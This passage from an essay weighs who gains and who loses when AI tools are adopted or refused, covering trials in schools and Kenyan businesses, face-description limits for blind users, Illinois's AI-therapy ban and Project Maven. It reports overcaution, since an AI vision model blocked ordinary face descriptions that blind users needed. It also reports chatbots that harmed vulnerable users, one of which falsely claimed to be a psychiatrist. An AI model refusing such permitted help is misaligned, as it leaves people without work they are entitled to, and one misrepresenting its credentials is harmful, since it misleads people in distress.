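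Teachers can also use AI badly. In another Turkish trial in the Stanford review, which covered 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils, Sungu and colleagues gave teachers a GPT-4o assistant for one semester. Average exam scores did not change, but pupils became less motivated and less confident, though nobody had told them their teachers were using AI. Scores fell among pupils whose teachers had performed below the median before the trial. The teachers mostly used the assistant to write materials and revised them little, and weaker teachers may be the least able to spot poor materials.

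None of the studies shows whether the gains last. Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet of long-term learning gains from AI. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* reports an OECD finding that improvements in pupils' work often disappear, and sometimes reverse, once pupils lose access to AI.

### Business advice in Kenya

Small businesses are a different test, because owners have to act on the advice as well as understand it. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs through Facebook advertisements. The entrepreneurs ran businesses such as poultry farms, fast-food joints and shops selling computer access. Half got unlimited use of a GPT-4 adviser through WhatsApp, which answered each question with three to five practical steps. The others got a standard business guide. Earlier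 research had found that people rarely read such guides, so the trial came close to comparing the adviser with no help at all.

On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to revenues and profits. The plausible effects ranged from a small loss to a gain about as large as human business training usually produces. Owners whose businesses had been performing above the median earned about 15 per cent more with the adviser, while those below it earned 8 to 10 per cent less. The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain, and the gain could well be due to chance. Otis and colleagues had planned this comparison before they saw the results, rather than searching the data for a striking subgroup.

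The 2024 draft attributed the uneven results to struggling owners asking for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that struggling and more successful owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but chose to act on different parts of it. A stronger model than GPT-4 might fix the problem if the AI adviser failed on hard questions. But if owners picked the wrong suggestions from a sensible list, they might still choose badly with a stronger model, and would need someone who knew their business to help them choose.

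The median owner in this trial was 26 and had a college degree, so these were not the poorest people in Kenya. If some of them lost money by following the advice, it would be rash to assume that owners with less schooling would do better.

### Who gains most

Pupils who were already doing better also gained more in the school trials. In Edo, these were pupils from better-off homes and those with higher previous marks, and in Sierra Leone they were pupils who were stronger in maths. De Simone and colleagues suggest that poorer pupils gained less because many had hardly used a computer before. Girls in Edo appeared to gain more than boys, but a girls-only school that started from a low level may account for this.

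The pattern has exceptions. In a Taiwanese trial in the Stanford review, software that chose each pupil's next exercise helped beginners and pupils at lower-ranked schools most. When American tutors got live suggestions from AI, the pupils of the weakest tutors gained most. Walker and colleagues conclude that there is still too little evidence to show whether AI widens or narrows educational inequality.

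That some people gain less from a tool is a poor reason to refuse it on their behalf. The poorer pupils in Edo still learned more than they would have without the programme, and taking it away from everyone would have narrowed the gap but left them worse off. The weaker businesses in Kenya, however, did worse with the adviser than they would have without it. Someone who speaks for the poor in an argument about AI needs to know whether the poor gain less or lose, and the average effect alone does not show this.

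### Better than nothing

Defenders of AI in poor countries often argue that an imperfect tool is better than nothing. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some people have no access to a competent professional, and will not have it soon.
2. An AI tool would do them more good than harm compared with going without.
3. Introducing the tool would not take away help that they or others already have.
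4. Nobody could help them more with the same money.
5. So people who block the tool make them worse off, and should not do so.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. The trials above mostly test whether the tool does more good than harm. It probably did in Edo and Sierra Leone, but not for the Turkish pupils with the unrestricted chatbot or for the weaker Kenyan businesses. At Penda the tool was cheap and apparently safe, with a small and uncertain benefit to patients' health.

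People also assume too easily that the alternative to AI is nothing. Penda's patients had a clinical officer, the Edo pupils had a school, and the Kenyan business owners had phones, friends and the internet. People with a weak service, unlike those with none, can lose it. "Better than nothing" therefore applies to fewer people than those who use the phrase tend to suppose, though it does apply to some, such as a sick person in a village with a phone signal but no clinic within reach.

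The trials also do not test whether a tool takes away other help, or whether the money could have done more elsewhere. Those premises depend on what governments, charities and patients do once the tool exists.

### An invented clinic

In an invented example, 1,000 people in a district fall ill. A clinic can see 200 of them, treats 90 per cent of those correctly and harms nobody. The other 800 get no care. A health ministry then offers them a medical chatbot, which treats half of its users correctly and harms 5 per cent, for example by telling someone with a serious infection to rest at home when she would otherwise have borrowed money for a taxi to hospital.

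| What the ministry does | Treated correctly | Harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the clinic, adds no chatbot | 180 | 0 |
| Keeps the clinic and adds the chatbot | 580 | 40 |
| Halves the clinic and adds the chatbot | 540 | 45 |
| Doubles the clinic, adds no chatbot | 360 | 0 |

Whether the chatbot is worth having depends on how bad a harm is compared with a missed treatment. Compared with the clinic alone, the chatbot leads to 400 more correct treatments and 40 harms, so it is worth having if one harm is less bad than ten missed treatments. Compared with a doubled clinic, it leads to only 220 more correct treatments and the same 40 harms, so it is worth having only if one harm is less bad than five and a half missed treatments.

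Suppose a doctor thinks that one harm is as bad as seven missed treatments. She should welcome the chatbot if the ministry would otherwise change nothing, and oppose it if the ministry would otherwise double the clinic. So two people who agree on every number in the table can disagree about the chatbot because they are comparing it with different alternatives.

Halving the clinic leaves 40 fewer people treated correctly and five more harmed than keeping it whole alongside the chatbot. The cut therefore can't be justified on medical grounds, however harms are weighed. A minister could still defend it by comparing it with the year before the chatbot arrived, when only 180 people got correct treatment. Even by the doctor's standard, 540 correct treatments and 45 harms are better than that. But the district's improved total doesn't show the loss to the 100 patients whom the clinic no longer sees.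 The clinic would have treated 90 of them correctly, while the chatbot treats 50 correctly and harms five.

The same loss can happen without any cut. If 100 people who could have gone to the clinic ask the chatbot instead because it is quicker, the result is again 540 and 45.

The example also overstates the chatbot's benefit by counting every correct treatment as a gain. Many illnesses clear up without care. At Penda, treatment failed for only about 2 per cent of patients, and some of the others would probably have recovered without seeing anyone. If 200 of the chatbot's 400 correctly treated users would have recovered anyway, it brings 200 gains and 40 harms. It is then better than the clinic alone only if one harm is less bad than five missed treatments, and the doctor should oppose it.

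The choice between a chatbot and a second clinic may be unrealistic. At Penda's four cents a patient, running the model for 800 people would cost $32, which would not pay for another clinic. Even with phones, translation, supervision and someone to answer complaints, a chatbot would probably cost much less than doctors and nurses. This weakens the objection that the money should go to a clinic instead, but such a large saving also gives a government short of cash a strong reason to cut clinics.

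### A second-class service

Critics of the "better than nothing" argument accept that a cheap tool may help in the short run, but reply that it becomes a second-class service. They argue that rich people keep their doctors and tutors while poor people get software, which gives officials an excuse not to provide anything better.

The trials provide no direct evidence of such substitution. They lasted weeks or months, and nobody in them lost a clinician or teacher because of AI. Testing for substitution would require tracking staffing and budgets for years after a government adopted a tool, and comparing them with those in places that did not adopt it. Until then, both the claim that AI will displace professionals in poor countries and the claim that it won't are predictions.

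There are reasons to take the prediction seriously. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford medical researcher who was not involved in the Penda trial, told Michigan Public that AI might eventually deal with patients itself, and that the possibility of wider access to care excites him most. De Simone and colleagues cite an estimate that sub-Saharan Africa will need 21 per cent more secondary teachers a year by 2040. They present chatbots as a complement to teachers, but a finance ministry that cannot hire that many people may see them as a substitute.

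A government that cited these trials to justify running either program without staff would be misusing the evidence, because neither trial tested that. Every Penda patient saw a clinical officer, who could ignore the program's advice, and teachers supervised every chatbot session in Edo. Nicholas Okumu, an orthopaedic surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, warns that even approved AI can cause harm and that oversight must stay active, which requires staff.

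A cheaper substitute isn't always worse, though, and whether it is second-class depends on its results rather than on whether a human provides it. The Stanford review describes a year-long Brazilian trial with about 19,000 pupils at 178 public schools. Some got feedback on their essays from software alone, some from software and human graders, and some from neither. Pupils who got feedback from software alone wrote better essays than those who got none. Adding human graders brought no further improvement, although pupils thought the combined feedback was better. A school might therefore have done more good by using the graders' time for something else.

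The history of educational technology offers some support to the critics. Shah and colleagues recount a 2012 attempt to help undergraduates struggling with maths through online courses, which ended with lower pass rates than in the comparison group. In the last century, the psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to put his "teaching machines" into Harlem schools to raise literacy among Black children. Shah and colleagues add that Steve Jobs admitted, in the early days of the iPad, that his own children had not used one. In the Harlem and online-course cases, people offered machines to pupils whom schools had already failed, but neither case shows that schools cut teachers as a result.

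People can also gain access to a service on terms that harm them. Shah and colleagues cite research showing that as American schools handed out more digital devices, they also bought software to monitor pupils' use of them, and that this surveillance has been linked to more suspensions of Black pupils and more contact with the police. Poor pupils who depend on a school laptop can hardly avoid the monitoring, while a classmate with a computer at home can use that instead. A medical chatbot could cause similar harm if it collected patients' health records in return for free advice.

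Shah and colleagues also compare a chatbot with a calculator, which a school buys once. Chatbots are usually sold by subscription, so the company can change the price or the product after a school relies on it. The Edo programme used a free version of Copilot, and its low cost is one of the main reasons for recommending it. A state that built its English teaching around a free product would have little protection if the company started to charge. It could reduce the risk by keeping trained teachers and materials that work with more than one chatbot.

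These dangers are a stronger reason to attach conditions to a tool than to refuse it outright. A patients' group could accept AI Consult if Penda keeps its clinical officers, lets patients decline, and does not sell their data. The group could refuse a chatbot that replaced the officers. These choices would protect the 200 people in the invented district who can already reach the clinic. The other 800 have no officers to keep. If the group refused any chatbot until the ministry built a second clinic, those 800 would bear the harm of waiting, so they should have the main say in whether the wait is worth it.

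## Denial: when a refusal takes a useful tool from someone

Critics of refusal use the word "denial" for two different kinds of loss, and the refuser has different obligations in each case. If a patients' group persuades the ministry to drop the chatbot plan, the 800 people in the invented district who cannot reach a clinic are left as they were, because they never had the chatbot. A blind man whose phone described his children's faces last week but will not do so today has lost something he had begun to rely on.

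### Four kinds of denial

Taking away a tool people already use can do the most damage, because they rearrange their lives around it. A blind man with a good app may stop asking his neighbour to read his letters, and the neighbour may get out of the habit. If the app then disappears, he can end up worse off than before he had it, with nobody to read his letters. Anyone who removes such a tool should first find a substitute, warn its users and give them a reason they can dispute.

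Withholding means keeping back a tool that already exists. The person who wants it is no worse off than before, so she can complain only that somebody is keeping her from an improvement. The strength of that complaint depends on who is withholding the tool. A company that keeps a product off the market fails to help her, but she can look for another seller. A legislature that forbids the product also stops everyone else from helping her, so it owes her evidence that the product is dangerous and owes the makers a way to prove otherwise.

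When a company declines to develop a tool, it is hard to name anyone who has lost it. The company owes the public little beyond saying plainly what it will not make, so that people can look elsewhere. It owes more to customers who cannot easily leave, such as people who rely on its devices to speak.

People who choose not to use AI themselves take nothing away from others. A teacher can write her lessons without AI, but if she also forbids a dyslexic pupil to use a proofreading program, she is withholding a useful tool from that pupil, and her own abstention does not excuse that.

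### Facebook stops naming people in photos

Facebook's automatic alt text describes photos for people who use screen readers. Until late 2021 it could also name the user or her friends, by matching faces in the photo to people who had opted in to face recognition. In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti (2021), the company's vice-president for AI, announced that it would end the matching within weeks. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in, and the company would delete over a billion face templates, the records it used to recognise people. The same day, it added a note to *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind* (Facebook, 2021), a post from ten months earlier, warning that descriptions would no longer include names.

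The descriptions had identified people in only about 4 per cent of photos, but those photos showed the user herself or people she knew. Sighted users lost suggestions about whom to tag and alerts about photos of themselves. Blind users lost the ability to tell that a photo showed an old school friend, which a sighted person can do by looking.

Pesenti attributed the decision to growing public concern about face recognition and the lack of clear rules from regulators. He acknowledged the loss, using the school friend as his own example of a "difficult tradeoff". He promised to work with blind people on improving the descriptions and said that those most affected should take part in the debate. But he did not claim that the company had consulted blind users before deciding.

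An exemption for blind users would have been awkward but possible. Everyone the software named had opted in, but naming people requires stored templates, and deleting the templates was the main protection. Facebook could have asked each user whether blind friends might go on recognising them, and deleted the templates of those who didn't agree. It could also have tried matching faces on the user's own phone, which Pesenti described as promising for the future.

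The company did leave exceptions for unlocking accounts, verifying identity and preventing fraud. *How we are using facial recognition technology on images*, from Facebook's parent company Meta, describes using face recognition again to catch scams that misuse people's images and to confirm who owns an account. Pesenti had reserved these uses, so Meta broke no promise. But they show that the company could run face matching under conditions when it had a strong enough reason, which makes it harder to believe that it could not have arranged something for blind users.

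### Microsoft keeps an exemption

Seven months after Facebook's announcement, Microsoft restricted the face software it rents to other companies, as its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* describes. From June 2022, customers needed approval to identify people or verify their identity, and Microsoft based its decision on who they were and what they planned to do. Microsoft also withdrew features that guessed a person's emotion, gender, age, smile, hair and make-up, and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. Software that only detects whether a photo contains a face stayed open to everyone.

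Microsoft's responsible-AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that experts inside and outside the company had objected to the emotion feature. As Biometric Update reported, they pointed out that scientists do not agree on what emotions are, that guesses about emotion may not hold across regions and groups of people, and that the feature threatened privacy. According to Fortune (2022), Microsoft kept the withdrawn features in its own accessibility tools, including Seeing AI, so blind users could still use them after commercial customers lost access.

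The withdrawal mainly hurt businesses that had built products on the withdrawn features. These may have included a small developer with a rival app for blind people, who would have had no obvious way to get the features that Seeing AI kept. An exemption that covers a company's own product helps disabled people, but it also protects the company from competitors. Microsoft can also widen its exemption without asking anyone.

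Not all of the reasons for the ban support the exemption. A shop that photographs its customers to guess their moods invades their privacy, while a blind woman using an app to describe a family photo does not invade anyone's privacy in that way. But if software cannot reliably identify sadness, it is no more reliable when a blind woman uses it. The exemption is easier to defend for descriptions of hair and beards than for descriptions of emotions, unless the app makes clear that the emotions are guesses.

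### Be My Eyes loses faces and gets them back

The volunteer service Be My Eyes began testing an AI describer built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023. Jonathan Mosen, a blind businessman in New Zealand, used it to tell the shampoo from the shower gel in a hotel bathroom. Some months later the app stopped describing faces to him, with a notice that they had been obscured for privacy. According to a 2023 report in the Deccan Herald, one of OpenAI's reasons was that Illinois and European countries require consent for the use of biometric data such as faceprints. OpenAI was also concerned that the model might judge someone's gender or emotional state, or make up a name for a person who was almost famous.

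OpenAI applied much the same caution to sighted people. Users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on the same technology, got a message that a "privacy blur" was hiding faces. They could look at the photo themselves, so they lost almost nothing, far less than blind users lost under the same rule.

In September the app went further and blocked any image that contained a face, according to David Redmond, who used it and wrote about it for an Irish sight-loss organisation. He describes boiling anger in Facebook groups. On 18 September Be My Eyes sided with its users in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), calling the omission "frustrating and disappointing". It said that nobody was asking the app to identify people, only to describe them, so that blind people could check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. The next day the app stopped blocking faces. When Redmond asked why,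 the chief executive confirmed only that the feature was working.

A week later, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) that it was designing safeguards to let Be My Eyes describe faces without naming anyone. Everywhere else, the model would refuse most questions about sensitive traits such as race. OpenAI reported that the model refused more than 98 per cent of requests to identify a person.

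Blind users influenced this decision, but mainly by complaining after it was made. By September the test had 16,000 users, who asked for about 25,000 descriptions a day, and OpenAI acknowledged that testers had repeatedly raised the question of faces. The blog Birchtree quotes the Be My Eyes chief executive as saying that OpenAI acted on his team's "very direct feedback." The restriction was partly for the benefit of the people in the photos, but they had no comparable representative. An OpenAI researcher had told reporters that the company would accept it if the public didn't want this, but strangers in the background of a photo had no way to tell the company what they wanted.

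The distinction between describing people and naming them was also less firm than Be My Eyes suggested. Redmond writes that the app once gave him someone's name without his asking. OpenAI says it hopes to let blind people identify others one day, if it can deal with privacy and bias. That would widen the exemption considerably.

### Illinois bans AI therapy

The Illinois case differs because the refuser was a state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, which the governor signed on 1 August 2025, forbids anyone to provide or advertise therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and records, but they may not let it talk to clients as a therapist would, detect emotions, or draw up treatment plans without their review. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer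 support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy.

The state's licensing department (IDFPR), legislators and the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers developed the law together, according to the department's press release, *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025). The release lists protecting the jobs of the state's mental health workers among the law's benefits. Experts testified at a legislative hearing in 2024, and both chambers voted unanimously for the law. The press release credits no patient organisation. The social workers had an interest in the result, though that does not make their concerns false. People waiting for an appointment had a different interest and apparently no comparable role in drafting the law.

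Because of the law, Ash, an app its makers advertise as the first AI designed for therapy, soon stopped letting people in Illinois set up a profile, as Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) reported. A later message urged users there to email their legislators, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Ash's makers complained that the law banned apps like theirs but not the general chatbots it was meant to control. They had a commercial motive, but the Associated Press also found that many of the new state laws do not cover programs such as ChatGPT, which people use for therapy although nobody markets them for it.

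Other states followed. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada, but their rules are quite different. According to *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI* (Lopopolo, 2026), Tennessee's law bars chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, so a chatbot can still talk about depression if it does not claim a licence.

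### Do therapy chatbots work?

Researchers have tested therapy chatbots in randomised trials, with encouraging but limited results. The best-known trial assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders either to Therabot, a chatbot from a Dartmouth team, or to a waiting list. Among the 106 who got Therabot, depressed participants' symptoms fell by 51 per cent on average, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). That figure compares people with their own earlier scores, and some would have improved anyway. But after eight weeks, Therabot users also had clearly milder symptoms than people on the waiting list.

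That is the right comparison for someone on a waiting list, but it is much less informative for someone who could see a therapist next week. The people running the trial also monitored every conversation and stepped in when the chatbot gave a bad answer, which an ordinary app may not do.

*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* reports a trial that assigned young adults to an AI platform, group therapy or a waiting list. Of those who began with depression in the clinical range, 46.5 per cent of the AI group no longer met the cutoff afterwards, compared with 26.4 per cent in group therapy. For anxiety the figures were 56.5 and 10.4 per cent. Neither treatment helped with post-traumatic stress. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) appears to summarise the same trial, so the two should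 probably count as one piece of evidence. The trial did not compare the AI with weekly sessions with one's own therapist.

Specialised chatbots may not work better than general ones. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to filling in questionnaires only. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with questionnaires alone, and neither had a significant effect on anxiety or well-being. The two chatbots did not differ significantly, though a trial of that size would miss a modest difference.

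*Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, found consistent short-term reductions in depression but mixed results for anxiety. In the earliest of the trials, students who used a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks did about 0.44 standard deviations better on depression than students who only got information. That would put the average Woebot user ahead of about 67 per cent of the other group. Few of these results show what happens months later.

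### The harm chatbots have done

The worst known harms involve people who talked to general chatbots or to invented characters. Chatlani's *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* describes the Senate testimony of two parents. Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024 after becoming obsessed with a chatbot. Matthew Raine's son Adam was 16 and had been talking to one for months. Testimony can't prove that a chatbot caused a death, but the cases are serious enough to justify some kind of regulation.

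Chatbots have also claimed qualifications they don't have. Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI in May 2026 after a state investigator found a character called Emilie that posed as a psychiatrist, according to National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026). The character gave him an invalid licence number and said it could assess whether he needed medication. The state sued under its existing medical practice law.

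Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* that harms from general chatbots have increased demand for purpose-built ones, but that little is known about how the makers of purpose-built chatbots keep users safe. Small trials cannot fill this gap. Even if none of Therabot's 106 users had come to serious harm, the true rate could have been almost 3 per cent, because a group of that size would still escape harm about one time in twenty at that rate. An app with a million users could hurt thousands at a rate far too low for such a trial to detect.

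The Illinois law matches this evidence poorly. It keeps the public from using programs built for mental health, the kind that showed benefits in trials, while the best-documented deaths followed conversations with programs it mostly does not cover. The law's supporters can fairly answer that Therabot under constant supervision is very different from an unsupervised app. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the Associated Press that chatbots rooted in science and monitored by humans could help people before they reached a crisis, but that nobody was selling such a product.

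### What people on waiting lists lose

Wright also pointed to a national shortage of therapists, high costs and uneven insurance coverage. Without the app, a person with mild depression who waits three months for an appointment might lose a few weeks or months of feeling somewhat better, and help when clinics are closed. Someone with post-traumatic stress would probably lose less, on present evidence. A suicidal person might be better off without the app, especially if it would have delayed a call to a crisis line.

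Anyone in Illinois can still open ChatGPT, which did about as well as the therapy chatbot in Kuta and colleagues' trial, so both the immediate loss and the protection are modest. Nicholas Jacobson, the psychologist who leads the work on Therabot, complained that Illinois had no clear way for a developer to show that an app was safe and effective. The loss may grow later, because even if he proves that Therabot is both, offering it there as therapy without a licensed professional in charge will still be illegal.

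Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada bills on behalf of social workers, called it "such a privileged position" to tell people with serious problems that there are too few therapists but "here's a bot". He is right about officials who offer a bot instead of hiring anyone. But the ban doesn't give people on the waiting list a therapist, and someone who already has one can support the ban without losing anything.

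### Refusing on conditions

Advocates of refusal can answer the denial objection by making refusals conditional. A conditional refusal specifies the uses it covers and what would end it, so that nobody loses a tool for longer than the reason lasts. Microsoft's limits on identifying people come closest to this, since customers could read the criteria and apply. Pesenti blamed the lack of clear rules but did not say which rule would bring back the names. OpenAI's block on faces ended within days, but users never learned exactly why. Redmond wrote that even the developers could not promise it would last.

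Illinois set no condition for ending its ban. Colorado did better in 2026 with an otherwise similar law. Therapists there may help test AI in research overseen by an ethics board and may use behavioural health technology authorised by the federal Food and Drug Administration, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders in Regulating the Use of AI*. This gives developers something to aim for. However, the exceptions apply to providers, so they will help patients who already have a therapist sooner than those waiting for one.

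Utah and New York set conditions on chatbots instead of banning them, as Lopopolo describes. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and prohibits the sale of what users tell them about their health. New York requires companion chatbots to detect signs of self-harm and direct the user to a crisis hotline. New York's rule is much better suited to preventing deaths like those described to the Senate than a ban on therapy apps is, because it covers chatbots that aren't sold as therapy. Whether it works depends on how reliably the software recognises a crisis.

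### Exemptions and how people get round them

The exemptions for Seeing AI and Be My Eyes are fairly easy to police because both depend on what the software does, and a company can test whether an app names strangers. A sighted person who got into Be My Eyes by pretending to be blind would get a description of a face she could already see, so the abuse would hardly matter. It would matter a great deal if the app identified strangers, and blind people might then have to prove their blindness to use it.

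The Illinois exemption for self-help depends on what a product claims to be, so companies have a reason to relabel their products. Earkick, a mental health app, described its chatbot as an "empathetic AI counselor". In September 2025 its makers changed this to "chatbot for self care" and kept the app available in Illinois. They said it never diagnosed anyone, and they may have been sincere, but a user gets much the same conversation under either label. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, asked in the Daily Herald whether a disclaimer would be enough to comply. If the exemption is read loosely, the law would forbid little, but a strict reading would close more apps.

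### Paying for people instead

Advocates also say that society should pay for the human service, so that nobody loses out when AI is refused. This is the right answer where a human can do the job and someone will pay. Be My Eyes lets users leave the AI and connect to a volunteer, who can describe a face. But many people would rather not show a stranger their family photos, and 25,000 requests a day are a lot for volunteers. Facebook encouraged people to tag their friends by hand, so blind users depend on others doing it. Microsoft did not need a substitute, because Seeing AI users lost nothing.

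In Illinois this answer fails for now. One sponsor said the law would ensure access to qualified professionals, and another said it "invests in the well-being of communities", but the Act provides no money for either. Its supporters' claim to be protecting patients would be much stronger if they had attached funding for more counsellors or a crisis line. Until the state provides that money, people who cannot get an appointment bear the whole burden of a policy adopted on their behalf.

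### When harm to bystanders is a good enough reason

A user's gain may not justify a tool that harms other people. Redmond compares the problem to taking a guide dog into a taxi, where society has decided that the blind passenger's right outweighs the driver's objection to the dog. He asks whether a blind person's right to a description should also outweigh a stranger's wish not to have software analyse her face, and says nobody has settled the question.

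A sighted person can see that a man has a beard and can recognise her own friends, but she can't name a stranger on the bus. Describing faces to blind people therefore puts them level with sighted people, as did Facebook's naming of friends who had agreed to it. An app that named every passer-by would go well beyond that, and a woman hiding from a violent ex-husband has a very strong reason to object to it. Sending a photo to a company's server is still more intrusive than a glance, so recognition on the user's own phone would be better.

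By this standard, Facebook had a good reason to delete a billion face templates but a weak one to stop blind users from recognising willing friends. Microsoft had a good reason for its decision, since shops and employers usually analysed people who had not asked for it. OpenAI was right to refuse to identify people but wrong to block ordinary descriptions, as it soon accepted.

This argument does little to support the Illinois law, because the person most at risk from a therapy chatbot is its user. Families suffer terribly when someone dies, but legislators do not usually forbid adults to take a risk for that reason alone. The case for the ban has to be that people in distress cannot easily judge whether an app is safe. Legislators accept similar reasoning for medicines, which sick people cannot test for themselves. This reasoning is strongest for children, and both of the sons in the Senate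 testimony were under 18. But a drug company can run trials and apply for approval, while the Illinois law gives makers of therapy chatbots no equivalent process.

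## Ceding design: whether refusal leaves the work to less careful builders

People who say that refusal keeps a useful tool from those who need it assume that nobody else will supply it. People who make the ceding objection assume that somebody else will build a worse version. The two objections therefore weaken each other. If a rival app had started describing faces to blind people the day after Be My Eyes stopped, critics could have complained only about the rival's quality.

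### What the argument needs

Set out in full, the ceding objection has four premises:

1. Someone else will build the system if the careful builder refuses.
2. The substitute will be less careful.
3. A careful builder who takes part can change how the system turns out.
4. Taking part does not itself speed up the work or make it respectable.

The conclusion that the careful builder should take part depends on all four premises. Suppose a police force wants software that matches faces from street cameras. Over ten years, a careless company's version would cause 100 wrongful arrests and a careful company's version 80. If the careless company is certain to get the contract otherwise, the careful one prevents 20 wrongful arrests by taking it. But if there is only a 70 per cent chance that anyone else would build the software, refusing leads to 70 wrongful arrests on average and taking the contract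 leads to 80, so the careful company would do harm by taking it, even though its product is better.

The other premises matter just as much. If refusing delayed the careless version by two of the ten years, there would be 80 wrongful arrests either way. If the police can switch off the careful company's safeguards, its version is as bad as the careless one. And if a second force buys the software because of the company's good reputation, when it would otherwise have bought none, the total rises to 160.

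### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to identify people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage, and Google was one of its contractors. In 2018 roughly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the work, according to The Next Web, and several resigned. Google let its contract, worth a few million dollars, expire.

Microsoft took up similar work in 2019 for about $30 million, and Amazon did so in 2020 for about $20 million, Data Center Dynamics reports. In *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, Poulson (2023) questions the common claim that Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over from Google, because public records do not show what Microsoft and Amazon went on to do. Palantir was also working with the Maven team in 2018, before Google's contract ran out, according to *How the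 U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Katrina Manson's book on the project.

Google's refusal did not stop Project Maven. Palantir's software, the Maven Smart System, puts data from drones, satellites and other sources on one map and lets a user choose a target and order a strike. By 2024 the Pentagon was extending it to thousands of users at five military commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

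The refusal may have slowed Maven, though not by much. Google's algorithms kept supporting Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then continued to use them, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Two large companies withdrew from Maven within about two years, and the Pentagon found suppliers both times.

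One member of the Maven team wrote on LinkedIn that ten civilians killed by a drone strike during the American withdrawal from Kabul would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. This is a guess by somebody with a stake in the project, and the software had been wrong more than half the time in its early use in Somalia. But if he is right, Google's refusal had an effect, and a critic cannot say both that refusing changed nothing and that it led to deaths by delaying the project.

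The effect of Google's absence on price is hard to judge, because the later contracts covered different work. In 2023 the Pentagon certified Palantir as the only suitable supplier of the Maven Smart System, and a buyer with one supplier has little bargaining power. Google's absence may have contributed a little to this, although Palantir had won with a different product from the one Google worked on.

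### Were the substitutes less careful?

Maven offers surprisingly little evidence that the builders who replaced Google were less careful. Kraus describes some alarming attitudes. One job applicant told the Maven team that he wanted "to reduce the non-American population", and the team reportedly celebrated the answer and offered him the job. But this was the Pentagon's own team, which had also been Google's customer, and Google would have had no say over its hiring. Nothing in Kraus's account shows that Palantir's software misidentified more people than Google's would have.

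Google's caution did not last either. After the protest it promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, but it dropped the promise less than seven years later. According to Fortune (2026), the protest had made Google wary of any defence work. But Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company agreed to let the military use its models for classified work. More than 560 employees had signed a letter against the deal.

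The protest's effects on law and public debate were mixed. It brought Maven national attention, but not long afterwards the project became exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests. At the United Nations, more than a decade of effort on autonomous weapons has not produced an agreed definition of "autonomy". The Pentagon still keeps a person in the targeting process, but one officer described approving the software's suggestions in quick succession.

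### A careful builder inside Maven

No one can know what Google would have achieved by staying in the project, but Anthropic later joined it and tried to set limits. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and its Claude models powered the language features of the Maven Smart System. Anthropic's terms of service restricted their use for mass surveillance within the United States and for fully autonomous lethal weapons.

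In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop those restrictions and allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which obliges Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google reached agreements to supply AI on classified networks. Anthropic's limits therefore restricted the Pentagon's use of AI only until the Pentagon objected to them.

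On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority, which did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company might change Claude's design to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. The ruling weakens the case for changing a military system from inside, because a careful supplier is worth having for its ability to build limits into the product, and that ability was the legal ground for removing Anthropic.

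A federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation under another statute was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost, and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

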